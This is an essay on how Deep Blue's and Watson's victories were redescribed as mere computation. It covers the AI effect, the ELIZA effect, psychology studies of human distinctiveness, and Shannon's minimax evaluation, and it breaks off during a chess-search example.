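# Deep Blue, Watson and the redescription of AI achievements as mere computation

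## The two contests and what had been expected of them

IBM built Deep Blue, a chess computer, and Watson, a question-answering computer, each to beat the best human players at a game. Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997. Watson won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants. After each victory, many researchers and commentators, and at times IBM itself, replied that the machine had shown no intelligence because Deep Blue had only searched very fast and Watson had only matched words by statistics. Such a reply is a *redescription*, which restates a machine's achievement in terms of its mechanism to deny that the achievement showed intelligence. Some people also drew conclusions from these redescriptions about how capable later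 artificial intelligence (AI) could become and whether its users would always control it.

### Why chess

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories and the founder of information theory, made the early case for chess as a research problem in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He argued that chess has sharply defined rules and a sharply defined goal, checkmate, that it is neither trivial nor too hard, and that its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. He also argued that, because people generally hold that skilful chess requires thinking, a machine that played skilfully would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon wrote this seven years before an IBM engineer completed the first full chess program, and the two responses he described are the two sides of the dispute that followed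 Deep Blue's victory.

Shannon hoped that getting a computer to play chess well would help solve similar but more important problems, such as translating between languages, routing telephone calls and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He thought these problems required general principles, something like judgement, and much trial and error. Chess requires them too, because no machine can work the game out to its end. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ variations from the starting position, assuming about 30 legal moves at each turn and about 40 moves a side. A computer that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

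In the February 1950 issue of Scientific American, Claude Shannon asked whether anyone could design a machine capable of "thinking", and proposed a chess-playing computer as a way to explore the possibilities. He said the computer's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) by Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. This forecast took almost forty years to come true. He also expected that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value, and that most theories in psychology would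 take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passages of the address in *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020).

Simon and Newell expected a machine chess champion to arrive alongside other advances in AI. They saw chess as one application of *heuristic* problem solving, the search for good answers where no systematic and efficient procedure exists. They believed the same approach would work on problems with verbal terms or vague goals, and gave the example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon told his audience that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had taken on.

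Both optimists and sceptics about AI could treat chess as a stand-in for the rest of the mind. Kasparov, a sceptic, easily won a two-game match in 1989 against Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. He said afterwards that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, and that this was impossible. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, sets this remark beside the hopes of many early AI theorists, who looked for the essence of pure intelligence in pursuits such as chess and expected the lessons to carry over to vision and language.

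### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a match of six games at tournament speed for a prize fund of $500,000. An eyewitness report, *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, gives the winner's share as $400,000. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under those conditions. Kasparov then studied the program's weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games, drew the other two and took the match 4–2.

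IBM doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second, and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on its chess knowledge. The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 at the Equitable Center in Manhattan, with a prize fund of $1.1 million, including $700,000 for the winner. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer-chess researchers, complained that the press had inflated a game into a test of human intellectual dominance. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, says many people saw the rematch as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with the human mind.

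Kasparov won the first game much as he had planned, by giving up material for better-placed pieces, a trade that computers were known for misjudging. The second game upset him. Deep Blue declined a short-term advantage and slowly squeezed his position until he resigned. He later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". Players following on the Internet soon found that he could have forced a draw from the final position. Kasparov said that he knew how computers played chess and could not explain how one had found such a subtle plan and then missed such a simple draw. He suggested that human players might have made the moves. IBM denied this.

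Three draws followed. In the sixth game Kasparov made a mistake on his seventh move, in a well-known opening, and resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Weber reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (1997) that no machine had beaten a chess champion in a traditional match before, though Kasparov kept the title he had held since 1985. Asked why he had lost heart before the last game, Kasparov said that he was a human being and was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding.

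Deep Blue's true strength remained uncertain. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and they pointed out that the machine had not proved itself against other leading grandmasters. Lev Alburt, a former United States champion, told Weber that he would bet $10,000 on Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the top 50, to beat it. Six games against one unsettled opponent were too few to resolve these doubts, and IBM retired the machine after its victory. Doubts about playing strength differ from a redescription, which accepts that the machine played well but disputes what that amounted to.

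### A quiz show as the next test

Around 2007, IBM Research looked for a challenge that would match the scientific and popular interest of Deep Blue and also bear on the company's business. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains the business case. Firms hold much of their knowledge in documents written in ordinary language, and employees need exact answers with reasons for them, but a keyword search returns a list of popular documents. David Ferrucci, who led the project, was also open about the publicity value. His slides of the same title (Ferrucci, 2010) listed "The Next Deep Blue" among the idea's attractions.

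The company chose *Jeopardy!*, a quiz that had been on American television since 1984. Three players face a board of 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, and the first player to press a button after a light comes on may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players have to judge how likely they are to be right before answering. On a few clues, players wager part or all of their winnings.

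A chess program is given a complete and exact description of its problem, whereas a *Jeopardy!* contestant often has to work out what the problem is. The category "Tutu Much" contains clues about ballet. In "Rhyme Time", the answer to "It's where Pele stores his ball" is "soccer locker". In "Lincoln Blogs", the president writes that Secretary Chase has just submitted something to him for the third time and that this time he is accepting it; the answer is Chase's resignation. The clues also cover a very wide range of subjects. Ferrucci and colleagues sampled 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer required, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver". About 12 percent of the clues named no kind at all. The 200 most common words covered less than half of the sample, so preparing the machine by hand for those kinds would have left most clues uncovered.

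The team estimated that a champion-level machine would have to answer about 70 percent of the clues, get more than 80 percent of those right, and take roughly three seconds over each. They compared their question with the one behind Deep Blue, which was whether a computer could compete with the best people at a task "thought to require high levels of human intelligence", and what technology that would take. They claimed less for the quiz than many had claimed for chess, writing that success would not settle the problem of question answering in the way that Deep Blue may have settled chess. IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound, and those that needed the host to explain special instructions.

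The match took place at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, after the team had worked for almost four years. Ferrucci was in the audience when Watson won on 14 January 2011 (Ferrucci 2013). The two games aired over three evenings, from 14 to 16 February, and their scores were added together. Jennings held the record of 74 consecutive wins, and Rutter had won more money on the show than anyone else, according to the Los Angeles Times article *IBM's Watson on 'Jeopardy'* (2011).

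Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reports that Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first evening, with Jennings at $2,000. By the end of the second evening, Watson had $35,734, Rutter $10,400 and Jennings $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM gave the $1 million first prize to two charities, while Jennings received $300,000 and Rutter $200,000. Under his last response Jennings wrote, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords", a line from *The Simpsons*.

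Watson's win needs qualifying too. When its confidence was high, Watson could press the button within 10 milliseconds, and in one round it was first on 24 of 30 clues. *IBM's Watson Defeats Humans in Jeopardy! Battle* (Information Today, 2011) quotes Jennings as saying that, even among people, the fastest thumb wins more games of *Jeopardy!* than the fastest brain. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that so few games, with so much depending on wagers, would not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions. They measured that by testing its accuracy and confidence over many clues.

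### Four terms and a chain of claims

Arguments about what the two victories meant depend on four terms. A *narrow system* performs well in one domain and cannot carry its skill to others. Shannon mentions a machine, built by Torres y Quevedo in 1914, that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king but had no rules for anything else. A *general system* performs well across many different domains, like a person who drafts a sick-leave policy in the morning and plays a decent game of chess in the evening.

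A *tool* acts only as its user directs and pursues no objective beyond the task given. The computer in *Star Trek*, which answers the crew's questions, is an example. People asked Ferrucci whether Watson was HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but he told Markoff that his team had the *Star Trek* computer in mind. A system is *goal-directed* if it selects actions by how well they serve an objective, whether or not it has any experience or desire. Shannon's proposed chess program is goal-directed because it compares its available moves and picks the one that promises the best position, with checkmate outweighing everything else. The two terms are not opposites, since the program is also a tool that seeks checkmate only in the game its user has set up.

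With these terms, the reasoning that often began from a redescription comes out as a chain:

1. The machine only computes.
2. So it is not intelligent.
3. So its successors will stay narrow.
4. So they will stay under control.

Each link is a separate claim and needs its own support. The claim that Deep Blue or Watson only computed is about mechanism, and the engineers' published accounts are direct evidence on it. Whether a machine that works this way lacks intelligence also depends on what intelligence is. Soon after the 1997 match, Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that Deep Blue lacked it, writing that its makers had created "the illusion of intelligence" and comparing them to the magician Harry Houdini. But a person could agree with them about Deep Blue and still expect later machines, built differently, to master many domains. The claim about control is also a forecast, about what a machine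 would do with its abilities, however few or many it had.

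## The AI effect: what it is, why it happens and when it is a mistake

Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue gave only an illusion of intelligence, and other critics had judged earlier programs the same way. Many AI researchers attribute such verdicts to the *AI effect*, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence, or a technique as AI, once a machine has it. They accuse critics of withholding credit only because a machine has earned it. If they are right, critics who conclude that a machine is not intelligent because it "only computes" are relying more on habit than on argument. But people use the name for three different changes of mind, and a person can make any one of them without the others.

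### A label, a criterion and an explanation

Sometimes the AI effect is only a change of label. Researchers get a technique to work, people in other fields adopt it, and after a while nobody calls it AI. Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of the field, described this in the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think* as an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorbed the programs that succeeded and AI researchers kept the unsolved problems. This happened to programs that read printed text or recognise speech. Writers credit John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, with a well-known version of the same complaint, that as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more. They usually quote it without a date or a publication, so it is safest to treat it as a remark that others remembered.

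The complaint came up within days of Deep Blue's victory. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Harris, Amsler and DeRose, 1997) is a set of messages to an e-mail discussion group for scholars who use computers in the humanities. The messages responded to a statement that Deep Blue did not use AI, which was IBM's own position. Another member, the AI researcher Larry Taylor, had called the statement ridiculous. He wrote that few problems had belonged to AI as plainly as chess since the fifties, and that nobody should take the victory away now that "we" had won. Steven DeRose agreed and added that every time AI succeeds in some special domain, that domain becomes "no longer AI".

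In the same message, DeRose denied that the victory meant much. An electric drill is also better than any person at what its makers built it to do, he wrote, and so is a pencil. He said comparing Deep Blue with human intelligence was like "comparing apples to poetry". He could consistently want Deep Blue to keep the label "AI" while seeing little human-like intelligence in it. People also change how they use the label for reasons unrelated to intelligence. During AI winters, when the field's reputation and funding collapsed, some researchers avoided the term, and in this century companies have put it on all sorts of products. Narrowing the label can distort forecasts, because the field seems never to succeed if people stop counting its successes as AI, but it does not settle whether a particular machine is intelligent.

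A *criterion* moves when people stop believing that a task needs intelligence. McCorduck also described this, in a passage quoted in *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025). Whenever somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". These critics deny that the ability belongs to the mind in the way they had supposed; they are not disputing the name of a research field.

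The most famous statement of the AI effect blurs the label and the criterion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it as "Tesler's Theorem": AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. He had it from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked on user interfaces at Xerox. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. “Larry” Tesler* (2013), Tesler recalls that they met in their first week as students at Stanford and had been friends ever since. Yet in *CV*, a page about his own sayings, Tesler objects to the popular wording and says that his actual words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

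Hofstadter's wording is about a field of research, while Tesler's is about a property of minds. Both versions rest on memory, since Hofstadter published his about nine years after the remark and Tesler wrote his down decades later. But Hofstadter's own commentary in the book fits Tesler's version better, because he explained that once somebody has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of "real thinking". Tesler also offered a motive for this, which is that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

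In other cases the critic keeps the same criterion but withdraws credit after learning how the machine works. In a 2002 *Wired* article by Jennifer Kahn, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people say it is just a computation. A program whose workings stayed secret might therefore keep its reputation for years.

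Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had described the same process in his 1966 paper on ELIZA, a program that conducted simple conversations. The paper opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Programs can dazzle even experienced observers, Weizenbaum wrote, but once someone explains the workings in plain language, the "magic crumbles away". The observer sees a collection of procedures, each easy to follow, and thinks that he could have written it himself. He then moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curiosities.

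Weizenbaum went on to say that he wanted readers to re-evaluate ELIZA in this way, and that few programs had ever needed it more. He published the explanation because he thought people gave his program too much credit. Anyone who cites this passage as a protest against the AI effect therefore misreads it.

### The opposite error and the honest correction

ELIZA ran a script called DOCTOR, which imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program returned this as a question. Users began to treat the output as a sign of understanding and concern. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that he had not realised how a very short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a program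 whose output involves little of either. In the 1990s, Hofstadter gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, although it only displays a fixed message.

The AI effect and the ELIZA effect are errors in opposite directions, and a rule that prevents one will encourage the other. Someone who never grants intelligence to a machine avoids the ELIZA effect, but would also deny it to a machine that had it. Withdrawing credit is reasonable when the behaviour turns out to be weaker evidence of intelligence than it had seemed, but this can sound the same as the AI effect. "It only rearranges your words" is a fair correction when said of ELIZA, but said of another program, it could be a way of refusing to look at what that program can do.

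One way to tell them apart is to ask which abilities the explanation shows to be missing. A person who learns how ELIZA works can predict that it will fail when a conversation depends on what the words mean, so the explanation shows that it lacks an ability users had credited it with. A person who learns how Deep Blue works will still lose to it at chess. In that case, the explanation can only show that it lacks the further abilities onlookers had inferred from its chess.

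The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article reprinted after the first match in February 1996, reports that Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, both felt that the machine had begun to show signs of intelligence. Friedel said that its tactics were somehow turning into strategy, and that "You can feel it. You can smell it." An explanation of how the machine worked could reasonably reduce confidence in Friedel's impression, but it would not show that choosing strong moves involves no intelligence at all.

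### A test for a moved goalpost

Critics of the AI effect often accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts. Three questions help to decide whether a critic has done so:

1. Did the critic state the old criterion before a machine met it?
2. Did the critic give it up for a reason other than the machine's success?
3. Could a machine ever meet the new criterion?

Asking about timing avoids wrongly accusing people who never accepted the criterion. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, dismissed Deep Blue in the same 1996 article as "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". He held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he had argued against mechanical thought in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* before the match. He had never offered chess as a sign of intelligence, so he did not move the goalposts, though his argument may fail for other reasons.

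The question about reasons is meant to catch circular arguments. Suppose a critic argues that a machine has done the task, that machines have no intelligence, and that the task therefore needs none. The second step assumes what is in dispute. An independent reason is one that could persuade someone who did not know who won, such as a demonstration that the task has a shortcut. Learning how the machine succeeded can supply such a reason, since its design may reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, but the fact that it succeeded is not enough.

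We learn nothing about a particular machine by applying a standard that no machine could ever meet. "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" is such a standard if someone holds it seriously. The Spokesman-Review quotes Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, who asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested a computer that plays go, or one that fills in a tax return without provoking an audit. A machine could meet either measure, and machines have since mastered go. Searle does worse on this test than on timing. He asked whether the computer worries about its next move, or about whether its wife is bored by the length of the games. No chess result could answer those questions, so on his view the match was never evidence for either side.

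The test can show that a critic changed their criterion, but not that the change was a mistake, since some criteria are wrong and should be revised. It also works only on people who put a criterion on record, and most commentators never do. The chorus of critics McCorduck describes may consist of different people each time, none of whom changed their mind.

### Hofstadter in 1979 and 1996

Hofstadter put a criterion on record near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he listed ten questions about the future of AI and gave answers he labelled as speculation. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no. There might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because chess bored them and they would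 rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an overview of one's own activity, including an ability to step outside the task. According to The Spokesman-Review, he also treated chess in that book as a creative pursuit, with the same open-ended scale of excellence as composing music or writing literature.

By February 1996 Hofstadter had changed his mind. Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match. Hofstadter called the game a watershed but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because a chess player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

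This looks like a clear case of the AI effect. Hofstadter stated the criterion in print, then dropped it when a machine came close to meeting it. According to the article, the gains computers had made over the previous decade persuaded him, so their success was at least part of his reason. He almost certainly knew of the pattern, since his own book had made Tesler's Theorem famous.

The other reading, which is stronger than it first appears, is that Hofstadter learned something about chess. In 1979 he had predicted what kind of program could reach the top. A program that beat the world champion and could do nothing else would refute that prediction, whatever one's view of intelligence. Deep Blue came close to doing this in 1996 and did it in 1997. It did not talk about poetry, and observers could establish that without any prejudice about machines. Since it was absurd to call Deep Blue generally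 intelligent, Hofstadter had to admit that top-level chess does not require general intelligence, as an unbiased person would have.

But in 1996 he went further and said that chess requires no *thought*. This is a larger claim than saying it requires no *general* intelligence, which concerns only how far the skill extends. The larger claim follows from the machine's success only if what the machine did was not thought. The comparison with flying illustrates that there can be more than one way to reach a result, so a player need not think as Kasparov does, but it leaves open whether the other way is a different kind of thinking.

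Herbert Simon, whose prediction of a computer champion by 1967 had failed, took the other side in the same article. He held that human thought combines a great capacity for recognition with selective search. Deep Blue combined enormous calculation with a sophisticated system for evaluating positions, and Simon said it could recognise useless possibilities and discard them. It combined the same elements as a human player in different proportions. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," he said. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect computers to catch up with people through selectivity rather than brute force. Both men admitted a mistaken forecast about chess, but they still disagreed about whether the machine thought. Simon had a stake in the answer because he had spent his career describing thought as something a program could do.

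Hofstadter's new criterion was music and literature, which he said require a soul. He thought chess was cerebral but lacked the emotional qualities that music deals with, such as mortality, resignation and joy. If a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing". The talk of a soul might have let him dismiss anything a machine produced, but he named an achievement that critics and listeners could judge, and he allowed that a machine might one day learn from experience and feel things as people do. He did not simply change his criterion again as programs improved. In a 2023 interview, after large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) had become widely available, he said that the progress of AI terrified him. He thought machines might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

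On balance, Hofstadter was right to give up the claim that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. He was too quick to conclude that chess needs no thought. Bias may account for that conclusion, but it does not easily explain why he admitted his mistake in a newspaper and then named a new achievement that would distress him.

Mihai Nadin, a scholar of computing and semiotics, defends such changes more generally in *Intelligence at any price?* (2023). He argues that performance alone does not make a machine intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how well the means suit the result. He proposes comparing machines with living beings by the energy and data each needs. On this view, someone who withdraws credit from Deep Blue after learning how much calculation it used has noticed a real difference between the machine and Kasparov.

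Nadin's criterion does well on two of the three questions. It gives a reason that does not depend on who won, and a machine could meet it by matching a person's performance with the same resources. Chess programs have made some progress towards this, since a program on a mobile phone can now beat strong masters. But Nadin proposed the criterion long after 1997, so it is not evidence that critics that year had it in mind. It also conflates whether a system solves a problem intelligently with how many resources it uses. A student who needs three times as many examples as her classmates still learns, though less efficiently.

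### Self-awareness and the reception of AlphaGo

Even if some changes of criterion are reasonable, the dismissals McCorduck described have been remarkably regular. Krašovec, a sociologist at the University of Ljubljana, attributes this regularity to the way people experience their own minds. He starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. On this theory, the model leaves out the underlying physical processes, and people experience it as an immaterial presence in their heads, which they call awareness. Krašovec argues that because people know their own intelligence only through this model, they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness.

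People also attribute awareness very freely, to toys, animals and characters in films. The audience at a puppet show sees the puppets as aware while knowing that they are not. According to Krašovec, people are comfortable with this double attitude towards a machine as long as it is plainly stupid, so ELIZA's users could enjoy the illusion. When a machine performs intelligently, the attitude becomes uncomfortable. If people grant the machine intelligence, they feel pushed to believe that it is aware, which they are sure is false, so they deny that it is intelligent. The ELIZA effect and the AI effect therefore both arise because people measure every intelligence by their own.

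If people deny that a machine such as Deep Blue is intelligent to avoid calling it conscious, as Krašovec suggests, their denial is unnecessary, because a machine could be intelligent without being aware. But Krašovec also claims that the AI effect was rare when programs were weak and became prevalent as they improved, while the ELIZA effect faded. The evidence for this trend is thin. ELIZA was a very simple program, yet it drew both reactions. The sociologist Sherry Turkle reported in *The Second Self* (1984) that some users tried hard to expose it as a "mere machine", while many more protected the illusion by avoiding questions that would confuse it.

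Newer evidence is even harder to reconcile with the theory. For the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people which mental capacities they ascribed to various beings. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity to feel below that of everything except robots. Participants thus granted a machine a good deal of thinking and very little feeling, a separation that Krašovec says the human mind cannot help resisting. A single poster cannot refute him, and questionnaire ratings may differ from gut reactions, but the link between intelligence and awareness looks weaker than he supposes.

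Krašovec's main case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, in 2016. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to win by examining every continuation. Krašovec writes that shortly before the match, computer scientists expected such a victory to be at least ten years away, and commentators described go as a game of creative intuition. He argues that critics afterwards demoted go to mere mathematics. He cites James Bridle, who in 2023 grouped go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles" and contrasted both with imagination and creativity. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri wrote in 2019 that the rules of go are fixed and its environment closed. Kate Crawford wrote in 2021 that AlphaGo's surprising moves were not magic, only "statistical analysis at scale". Meredith Broussard wrote in 2018 that AlphaGo "is not an intelligent machine" because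 it has no consciousness.

The tone did change, but this does not prove that anyone moved the goalposts. The people who said before 2016 that go needed intuition are not the people who later called it a puzzle, and Krašovec does not show that any of the four critics had ever held the earlier view. An earlier generation of writers may have admired go and a later one may always have thought little of it, without anyone changing their criteria.

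The four denials also differ. Broussard's, like Searle's, rests on consciousness, so no game could have counted for or against it. Gray and Suri's observation about fixed rules was just as true in 2014, and anyone could have made it then. It gives a reason, independent of the result, to doubt that skill at go will carry over to messier tasks, though it does not show that playing go well takes no intelligence. Crawford's comes closest to a pure redescription. Krašovec grants that AlphaGo played millions of games and analysed them statistically, but replies that Lee's brain fired billions of neurons during the match. Nobody concludes from this that Lee was merely doing neurochemistry. The reply defeats the inference from "this is a physical process" to "this is not intelligence", but it does not answer a critic who points to something that Lee could do and AlphaGo could not.

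Admirers of a machine can also choose their criterion for intelligence after seeing the result, and Krašovec is open to this charge. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that are based on sensing an environment and efficient in relation to it. He says that systems that learn from data meet this definition, whereas early AI programs were unintelligent because they only executed preset rules. This is itself a redescription, and it would seem to count against a chess program whose engineers wrote its rules by hand. He takes the definition from works published in 2019 and 2021, including an essay on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo.

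### Experiments on what people think is special about being human

Tesler's explanation, simpler than Krašovec's, was that people want to be special. Others have offered it since. In the 1997 messages about Deep Blue, Robert Amsler blamed "the fragile human ego" and wrote that because people like playing chess, they take offence when a machine does it better. He noted that nobody had taken the same offence when machines calculated the orbits of planets, although great mathematicians once spent their time on that work. Psychologists can test this explanation. If it is right, people who hear that machines are catching up should revise their idea of what makes humans human.

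Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University tested the AI effect after noticing how defensively people talked about AlphaGo. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the two psychologists listed ten human attributes they thought people share with AI, including doing computations, using language, using logic and remembering things. They listed another ten they considered distinctively human, such as having culture, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

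In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential various human attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin named this result the AI effect. Their five studies, including the first survey, had 5,111 participants in total. Further experiments addressed the possibility that people had only guessed what the researchers wanted, or that thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same result. In one of them, merely mentioning that AI was advancing raised the ratings.

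The researchers had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but they did not. Santoro told Simmons that participants still treated logic as central to human nature, even though machines may now be better at it. This part of the result matters most for Deep Blue, because a critic who moves a criterion declares that an ability no longer counts. Santoro and Monin's participants valued logic and language as much as before, and raised the value of love and belief. This change in what people value about themselves is compatible with giving Deep Blue full credit for its chess.

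In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they gathered their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public. They ask whether people who use such tools every day would still feel threatened. Later experiments have used different designs and produced mixed results, and none of those described here repeats the comparison with the article about trees.

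*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest support for a shifting criterion. It reports three experiments, with 920 participants in all, that varied how much agency (roughly, the ability to think and act for oneself) a robot appeared to have. People who saw a more agentic robot rated agency as less important to being human. Santoro and Monin had looked for this downgrading and not found it. In the second experiment, the estimated effect was −0.42 (95 percent confidence interval −0.60 to −0.23).

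In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu and colleagues attribute the shift to *distinctiveness threat*, the sense that robots are blurring the line between people and machines. But their figures suggest that threat explains only about a fifth of the total effect. The agentic robot raised the feeling of threat by 1.01, and each additional point of threat lowered the rated importance of agency by 0.08, so the effect through threat was about −0.08. The remaining −0.34 came about in some other way. Perhaps some participants simply reasoned that an attribute which robots have cannot be what defines a human. People can draw that inference without feeling threatened, and it is sensible if the question is what sets people apart.

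By contrast, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) reports that after reading responses from a language model, people rated their own agency and capacity for experience higher than before, but rated both as less unique to humans. People trying to keep humans distinct from machines would have had no reason to lower their ratings of uniqueness. The question differed from Santoro and Monin's, however, because an attribute such as breathing can be essential to humans without being unique to them.

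The reaction may also depend on how closely the machine resembles a person. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when people credited autonomous agents with a humanlike mind because of their social and emotional abilities, they came to judge real people as less human and closer to machines. When the agents had abilities incompatible with human ones, people contrasted humans with the agents instead. Deep Blue's inhuman speed might have encouraged the same contrast, but none of these experiments concerned a chess computer.

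The idea that explaining a system makes it seem less intelligent has had less support. Stone also gave participants news stories that described language models either in human terms or through a computational metaphor, and the framing had no measurable effect on the mental capacities they attributed to the models. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, participants watched short videos that presented the models in one of those three ways. The companion videos raised the mental capacities that people attributed to the models. A news story or a short video explains much less than reading a program line by line, as Weizenbaum's observer does, so Weizenbaum's point may still hold for people who follow the workings in detail.

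None of these experiments tested experts or asked participants to judge a system they understood, and most measured what people consider essential to being human rather than what they count as intelligence. A researcher who says that chess turned out not to need thought has usually studied the machine and can give reasons. Researchers may also have interests that the public lacks, such as a rival theory to defend or a grant to win, but these could lead them to give the machine more credit as easily as less. Even proof that they wish to feel special would not refute their reasons, because an argument with a suspect motive can still be sound. To find out whether experts change their criteria once a system meets them, psychologists would need to record those criteria beforehand and question the same people afterwards. Hofstadter's page of speculations from 1979 is valuable because it did this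 by accident for one person and one game.

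## What Deep Blue computed, and whether it was brute force

Hofstadter and Simon disagreed about whether Deep Blue thought, but both said it relied on an enormous amount of calculation. People usually call this *brute-force search*, which means finding a good move by examining very many continuations with little selection among them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, used the term for part of the process, but he also described much else that went into each move.

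### From a position to a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a *game tree*. The current position is the root, and each legal move or reply is a branch to a new position. Programmers count the depth of the tree in half-moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two. If a program could follow every branch to the end of the game, it could score each ending as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then work backwards using a rule called *minimax*. Each position where the program is to move gets the highest score among the positions it can move to, and each position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

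No computer can follow the tree to the end, so Shannon proposed stopping after a set number of moves and scoring the unfinished positions with an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives a position a score. His illustrative formula comes to this:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns), and m is for legal moves. If White is a knight ahead (+3) but has two more isolated pawns than Black (−1) and five fewer legal moves (−0.5), the position scores 1.5. Because the king is worth 200, checkmate outweighs any other gain.

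Shannon showed how the two parts combine in a small tree. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black's best reply leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first move, even if a blunder by Black would make another move better.

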